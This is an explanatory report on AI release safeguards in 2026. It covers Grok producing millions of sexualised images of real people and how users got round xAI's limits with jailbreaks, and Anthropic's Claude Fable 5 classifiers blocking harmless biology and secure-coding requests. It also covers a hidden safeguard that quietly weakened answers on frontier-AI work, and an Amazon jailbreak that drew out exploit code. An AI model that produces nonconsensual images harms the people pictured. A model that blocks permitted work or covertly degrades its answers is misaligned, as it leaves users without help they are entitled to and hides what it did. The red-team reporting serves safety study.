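| Copyleaks | 31 December | Watched a stream of Grok's images and counted conservatively | About one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute |
| New York Times | Nine days; images analysed from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted sorting of 20,000 random images out of 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children |

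CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample of that size, chance would shift the estimated total of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. If CCDH classified the images correctly, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

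The larger uncertainty is what counts as sexualised and whether the person pictured had consented. CCDH did not assess consent, as Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. Its total may include invented characters and adults who edited photos of themselves. This helps explain why Copyleaks estimated one image a minute and CCDH estimated 190. Copyleaks counted only images that looked nonconsensual, on one day, in the part of the stream it could see.

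The two large counts are fairly consistent. The New York Times figure works out to 200,000 images a day of women alone, and the CCDH figure to about 270,000 a day of women, men and children. Neither measures how many real people Grok undressed without their consent. Someone could estimate that by checking a random sample of Grok's edits to see whether the requester had posted a photo of themselves or of somebody else. Even if only one in ten of CCDH's images showed somebody else, there would have been 300,000 such images in eleven days.

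### xAI's restrictions and what got past them

At the start of January, X warned through its safety account that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This approach left the tool unchanged and relied on punishing people afterwards.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying users. The limit must have reduced the number of people who could make such images, and it gave xAI payment details that might help identify offenders. But it did not restrict what subscribers could ask for. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

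On 14 January, two weeks after Copyleaks' count, xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The company would also block the feature in places where it was illegal. These were the first restrictions aimed at the harm rather than at the number of users.

The restriction covered only part of the product. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people in images after that date, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, had already linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still online.

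Virginia likewise alleges that people could use the app and website to get around the limits. It adds that users openly traded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should block) and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. Rankin notes that the lawsuit draws heavily on earlier news investigations, which makes it weaker confirmation than it seems. In June, a separate report, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), described an investigation that had found explicit AI-made images still on Grok's platform. A platform can host images made before a restriction, so the finding is stronger evidence of poor removal than of a failure of the new filter.

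xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, disagrees with its critics about most of this. It says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The word "misuse" is generous to the company, because the tool accepted these requests in plain language. The company could settle part of the argument by publishing how many edits of real people Grok made each day in January, on X and in the app, and how many requests it refused.

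Few people seem to have been able to stop the launch. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A team that small could hardly have tested an image editor properly before launch, then monitored it over the New Year holiday while building new filters.

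### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Governments could act without waiting for xAI. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. A national ban works like a pause, but it applies in only one country and blocks the whole chatbot, including its harmless uses. It also doesn't stop someone in Texas from editing a photo of an Indonesian woman.

Other authorities began investigations. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened one into X, which could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

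The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, eleven months after the flood of Grok images. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok belongs in those reports because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. If the Commission agrees, X will have to write down such risks in advance. Outsiders would then have a record of what X expected, which they lacked for Grok's image tools.

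The EU has also banned AI tools that undress people, and the ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it, since she thinks the existing rules already covered Grok and nobody had enforced them. Her doubt is reasonable for a platform as large as X, but a small app that makes the same pictures would have escaped the duties that apply only to very large platforms.

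In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and accuses X of misleading the public in January about how well its changes worked. That accusation may be the easiest to test, because a court can compare what X promised in January with what users could still do. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, the first case of its kind, while other plaintiffs were arguing that the company itself was responsible.

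### Days from evidence to restriction

The starting dates below are approximate. For Gemini, the starting date is the Monday of the week when the images spread widely, although a few users may have noticed them earlier. For Sora, it is the launch date, because the videos appeared almost immediately, so the Sora figures are upper limits. For Grok, it is 31 December, the date of Copyleaks' count.

| Case | Restriction | Days | What remained |
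|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, false historical images | Pause on all images of people, 22 February 2024 | 3 | Copies already shared |
| Sora 2, studios' characters | Promise of opt-in control, 3 October 2025 | 3, to the promise only | Videos still spreading in mid-October |
| Sora 2, King | Block on his likeness, 16 October 2025 | up to 16 | Copies elsewhere; other dead figures |
| Sora 2, Cranston | Stronger filters, announced 20 October 2025 | up to 20 | Copies elsewhere; error rate unknown |
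| Grok, access | Paying users only, 9 January 2026 | 9 | Everything subscribers asked for |
| Grok, edits of real people | Block on revealing clothes, 14 January 2026 | 14, on X only | The separate app; many old images |

Google was fastest because it simply switched the feature off, which it could do before knowing how to repair Gemini. OpenAI and xAI kept their tools running while they worked on filters. If xAI had paused image editing on 3 January, within three days of Copyleaks' count, about 1.6 million of CCDH's 3 million images would not have been made, assuming that Grok produced them at a steady rate. The pause would also have prevented the images made after CCDH's count ended.

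How quickly each company acted also seems to have depended on whom the images hurt. Gemini's pictures embarrassed Google itself, so the company had a strong reason to stop them. Studios, a famous estate and an actors' union could threaten OpenAI with lawsuits and bad publicity over Sora 2. The women whose photos Grok altered had no such organisation behind them, and the tool was bringing xAI attention and perhaps subscribers. Three cases are too few to prove the pattern, and xAI may also have been slow because its safety team was small. Internal messages from the first days of January could show whether anyone at xAI proposed a pause, and why the company did not order one.

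## Safeguards that blocked too much: Claude Fable 5

xAI added its filter against undressing real people two weeks into the flood of Grok images. In June 2026 Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Fable 5. It built its filters before the launch, set them to block far more than it thought dangerous, and planned to loosen them later. This avoids early harm, but it opens a powerful model to the public in a useful way only if the filters can separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

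### One model in two forms

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, it said it hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic judged that its safeguards were strong enough and released one new model in two forms. Members of Project Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

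With this fallback to Opus 4.8, a person with a harmless request still gets a good answer instead of a refusal, and an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered the public. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8. But the fallback was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. According to the system card as revised two days after the launch (Anthropic, 2026), API customers got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

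Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, explains how the cybersecurity classifiers work. A simple detector reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation) and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated.

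### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

In a post on the safeguards, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's systems with permission. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders. Benign uses include debugging and writing secure code. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to block the first two categories and allow the last.

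A classifier can only estimate how dangerous a request is, so its developer must choose how suspicious a request has to look before the system blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A large margin catches more disguised attacks. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may unlock requests in the margin but nothing really dangerous. However, it sends many low-risk requests, and some benign ones, to the weaker model.

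In biology, Anthropic went further and sent most requests to Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough. Anthropic judged in the system card that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company later wrote that building a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

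Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would affect some harmless requests. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In its launch announcement, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

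### Why nearly all alarms are false

Suppose, as an invented example, that people hold a million sessions with a model and 100 of those sessions are harmful. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and about 40,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 400 is true. If Anthropic then cuts the false alarms by 85 per cent, about 6,000 remain, and about one alarm in 62 is true.

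The false alarms outnumber the true ones because harmful sessions are so rare. Even a classifier that caught all 100 of them would raise only one more true alarm. The share of sessions with an alarm is therefore almost useless for estimating how many harmful requests get through. In this example, it is 4 per cent whether the classifier catches every attack or none.

An average of under 5 per cent can also hide large differences between users. If each request had a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering a safeguard, the chance of triggering at least one would be 0.5 per cent in a session of 5 requests and 18 per cent in a session of 200. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 especially for long and complex tasks. Subject matters even more, since a biology student might get a fallback on almost every request even if a programmer never saw one.

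### High-school biology and secure code

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test from around the launch, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
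| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's new safeguards. The results show that the biology classifier sorted requests largely by topic and very little by danger, though fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that school biology was more likely to trigger it than virology.

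*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that professional testers had similar trouble. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35 per cent. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain more science than ordinary use does, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's estimate.

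In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56 per cent when each block counted as a failure. False alarms like these often gave users of Anthropic's apps a slightly worse answer, but API customers without a fallback got no answer, which could stop an automated job halfway.

Security professionals also complained. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, a security expert, said that a request to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so this was a false positive by the company's own definition. But the classifier had let through all 15 exam questions on computer security, perhaps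 because it reacted more to practical work than to textbook knowledge.

Even sympathetic observers thought the settings were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of blocked biology questions was "sometimes comically" broad, but he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model.

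Most of this blocking went as planned, because Anthropic had announced that it would block most biology and some harmless security work. It might have departed from the plan if far more than 5 per cent of sessions had triggered the safeguards, but only Anthropic has the records to check that.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that the launch announcement did not mention. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests less well without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Possible methods for weakening the answers included changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activations and making small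 changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break that rule would gain the most from doing so.

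In a later statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which the company said let it launch quickly with very few false positives. The argument has some force, since the broad, visible biology classifier was blocking questions about giraffes.

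Researchers began to object within hours of the launch, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help.

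Neyshabur's worry goes beyond what the system card described, because the safeguard targeted the development of large language models and Anthropic expected most coding work to be unaffected. But nobody outside the company could check whether it was. A medical researcher who got a poor answer about training a model could not tell whether the task was hard for Fable 5 or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Perhaps 0.03 per cent of requests were affected, but many more users had reason to doubt the answers they received.

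Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Students whose biology questions fell back to Opus 4.8 could see the notice and complain, and Anthropic asked users for such feedback. Users who unknowingly got a weakened answer would not have known to report it. A developer that plans to refine rough safeguards after launch needs those complaints.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He wrote that Anthropic was letting its own staff use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

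Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company said that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the new policy on 11 June, and the revised passage no longer contains the 0.03 per cent estimate.

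The release clearly diverged from the plan, because a safeguard that Anthropic had described in its launch documents lasted about a day in its original form. But the restriction stayed in place, so the reversal did not address Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wrote that Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

### Fewer alarms in biology and cybersecurity

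The first change to the cybersecurity safeguards after the launch made false alarms more common. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, and the classifier it added to restore access on 1 July flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic began the promised loosening with biology on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Users could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. If the tests reflected ordinary use, Anthropic now considered it safe to answer more than four in five of the biology requests that Fable 5 had been turning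 away.

According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, before the update some users had seen sessions stop in the middle of a task, and the blocking had become a running joke. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The safeguards still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. A better classifier may not help much, because useful research can involve dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's solution, as in cybersecurity, is to vet the researchers.

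Vetting took longer than the launch announcement suggested. In June, Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers would be able to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". Twelve weeks later, on 1 September, it reported that it had enrolled the first participants and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. The suspension accounts for less than three weeks of that time. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described its programmes for life scientists and security professionals as recently expanded.

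The main change in cybersecurity came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. The second figure partly reflects a change in the rules, because Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic used to block those searches on purpose, so allowing them reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

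Fable 5.1 still hands over requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and finding flaws in compiled programs, which is how most commercial software ships. Anthropic draws the line at compiled programs because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. The Fable 5.1 system card also reports that the classifier blocked significantly less coding that was purely defensive than before, but still more than Opus 5's safeguards did.

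Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the reductions of 60 and 55 per cent applied to the same kinds of request, Fable 5.2 would intervene 18 times for every 100 times Fable 5 did. At least by its own figures, Anthropic kept its promise to reduce false alarms.

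### Whether more harmful requests get through

A developer can reduce false alarms by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making the existing one less strict. Users notice the same improvement either way, but the second method lets more harmful requests through. Suppose, in the invented example above, the change that removes 34,000 false alarms also lowers the share of harmful sessions caught from 99 to 95 per cent. The classifier then misses five harmful sessions instead of one. The trade is worthwhile only if missing a harmful session is less than about 8,500 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true of a request to debug a simple virus, but it clearly isn't true of a request for help with a biological weapon.

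Anthropic says its safeguards became more precise without becoming weaker. It also had a commercial reason to loosen them. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The strongest evidence is on cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged nearly all the harmful examples. An automated attacker allowed 400 attempts per task had about as little success against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

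Anthropic also hired outside testers for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did get one, but Anthropic attributes the critical steps to a weaker model. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Both firms used the same tasks they had used to test Fable 5, so their results are the closest thing to an outside comparison before and after the change.

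A third firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the 3/n rule for trials with no failures, the result for harmful questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Gray Swan was trying to defeat the safeguards, so they probably fail less often on plainly worded questions.

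These results make a large loss of protection in cybersecurity unlikely, but Anthropic paid the testers and published their findings in its own system card. Anthropic also deliberately lets through some requests it had classed as ambiguous, because Fable 5.1 now searches source code for flaws. It argues that defenders gain more from this than attackers, but concedes that attackers sometimes benefit too.

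The evidence on biology is much thinner, although Anthropic considers misuse there potentially catastrophic. The company wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. In its August announcement, it did not report how often the old and new classifiers missed such content, or name any outside organisation that had tested the new one. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that finding concerned cybersecurity and dates from June, before Anthropic loosened the safeguards.

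An independent body could settle much of this by running the same harmful requests through the old and new classifiers and publishing how many each one missed. If the catch rate had fallen from 99 to 95 per cent, a test with about 280 requests per version would detect the drop four times out of five. The requests would have to resemble those of skilled attackers and stay secret, so that Anthropic could not train on them. Anthropic stores requests for 30 days, which could make this difficult. ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests at the launch because it did not want to hand over its private questions.

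## A release halted by government: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US Department of Commerce put Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders, under export controls. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that night. It controlled how strict Fable 5's safeguards were but not, for much of June, whether anyone could use the model. The argument for staged release assumes that the developer sets the length of each stage, but in this case a government ended one stage and chose when the next could begin.

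### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic cited in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said that the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

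Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

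| 2026, Eastern time | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | US government |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export control order arrives | Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models go offline for everyone | Anthropic, to comply |
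| 26 June | Mythos 5 may return to selected US institutions | Commerce Department |
| 30 June | The controls on both models end | Commerce Department |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter. The time of the shutdown comes from a user report in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which describes a script that kept sending the model a greeting until, at 9:59 p.m., it got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Some accounts date Fable 5's return to 18 June, but Anthropic gives 1 July, and Herrera and Nolan wrote on the evening of 18 June that nobody yet knew how it would come back.

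The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models, wherever that person lived. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, so the company cut off access for everyone.

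It did so less than five hours after the letter arrived. Because a developer can withdraw a hosted model that proves faulty, a government can also have a hosted model withdrawn just by ordering the developer to do it.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

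An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, but neither disputes that officials asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic did not agree to one.

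The charge that Anthropic refused to repair the flaw is weaker, because the eventual repair was a newly trained classifier, which the company could hardly have built and tested in 90 minutes. In that time, it could only have paused access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that either a repair or a pause would have prevented the order, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Whether Anthropic should have paused access depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

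### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. In its later tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If these results are right, a freely downloadable model could have given an attacker everything shown in the examples in Amazon's report.

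However, the tests cover only those examples. The officials feared that the same technique might unlock the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Testing that would require using the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it did not report a test of this kind.

The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rules. The company described the work that the technique made possible as routine and defensive, on the border of what Fable 5 should block. But in its list of cybersecurity uses, Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks automatic exploit generation. The exploit may have been harmless, but the safeguards still let through a kind of request that they were supposed to stop.

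Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed by Sy and Hudgins for PBS, said that many security experts who had seen the report also considered the order an overreaction. Two weeks after the order, though, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still called the severity contested.

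The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, would have the most useful opinion. Anthropic reported that CAISI praised both the original version of Fable 5's safeguards and the version with the new classifier. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

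Both accounts can be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap. But only Anthropic has reported CAISI's view, and Kessler did not describe what the evaluation had found. The Commerce Department could clear this up by publishing whatever assessment it had on 12 June.

### Why the order also covered Mythos 5

The jailbreak explains why the order covered Fable 5, but not why it covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak mattered because it might give Fable 5's users some of Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The vetted partners who used Mythos 5 already had those abilities, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them.

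Lutnick's stated reason fits Mythos 5 better. According to iTnews, he wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials had reportedly worried for weeks about who was on Anthropic's partner list. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off one telecoms firm when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the same Post report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

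*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a more serious claim, that officials suspected a group linked to China of having used Mythos. The story relied on one unnamed person, who did not say which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. Nobody has published evidence for the claim, and Lutnick's letter, as reported, referred to a risk, not an actual breach.

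Politics may also have played a part. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found the label retaliatory in August, but an appeals panel upheld it in September. Neither ruling concerned the export controls.

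### A voluntary process and a compulsory order

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for releasing powerful models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives officials 60 days to design a framework with developers. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and may choose those partners together with officials. The section describing this process does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

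The executive order also leaves government departments' existing powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because its product might reach foreign military intelligence.

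Mayer Brown considered the use of both grounds new. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the department soon lifted the controls, which may have left the court little to decide.

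Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter because this kind of order did not require a formal review. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. The framework is therefore legally voluntary, but a developer that ignores it has good reason to fear a letter like Lutnick's. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 received partial approval, though Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite optimal.

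Developers outside the process can't easily find out what it requires. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August that companies were reviewing a draft framework in Washington and that the White House did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework that month but had still not released it in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the secrecy. A company can plan around a 30-day review if it knows the rules, but Anthropic had notified officials in advance and the government still halted its model's release three days after launch.

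### The terms of the return

The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

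*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the second letter set three conditions. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic chose 1 July for Fable 5's return, and has released models since then with the possibility of renewed controls in mind.

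During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. They settled for a much weaker safeguard, a classifier Anthropic trained that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic said that the answers in the remaining cases might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure gives little indication of how well the classifier blocks new techniques, or even variations on the old one. The change also caused more false positives in ordinary coding.

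Anthropic also made a series of promises, only some of which outsiders can check.

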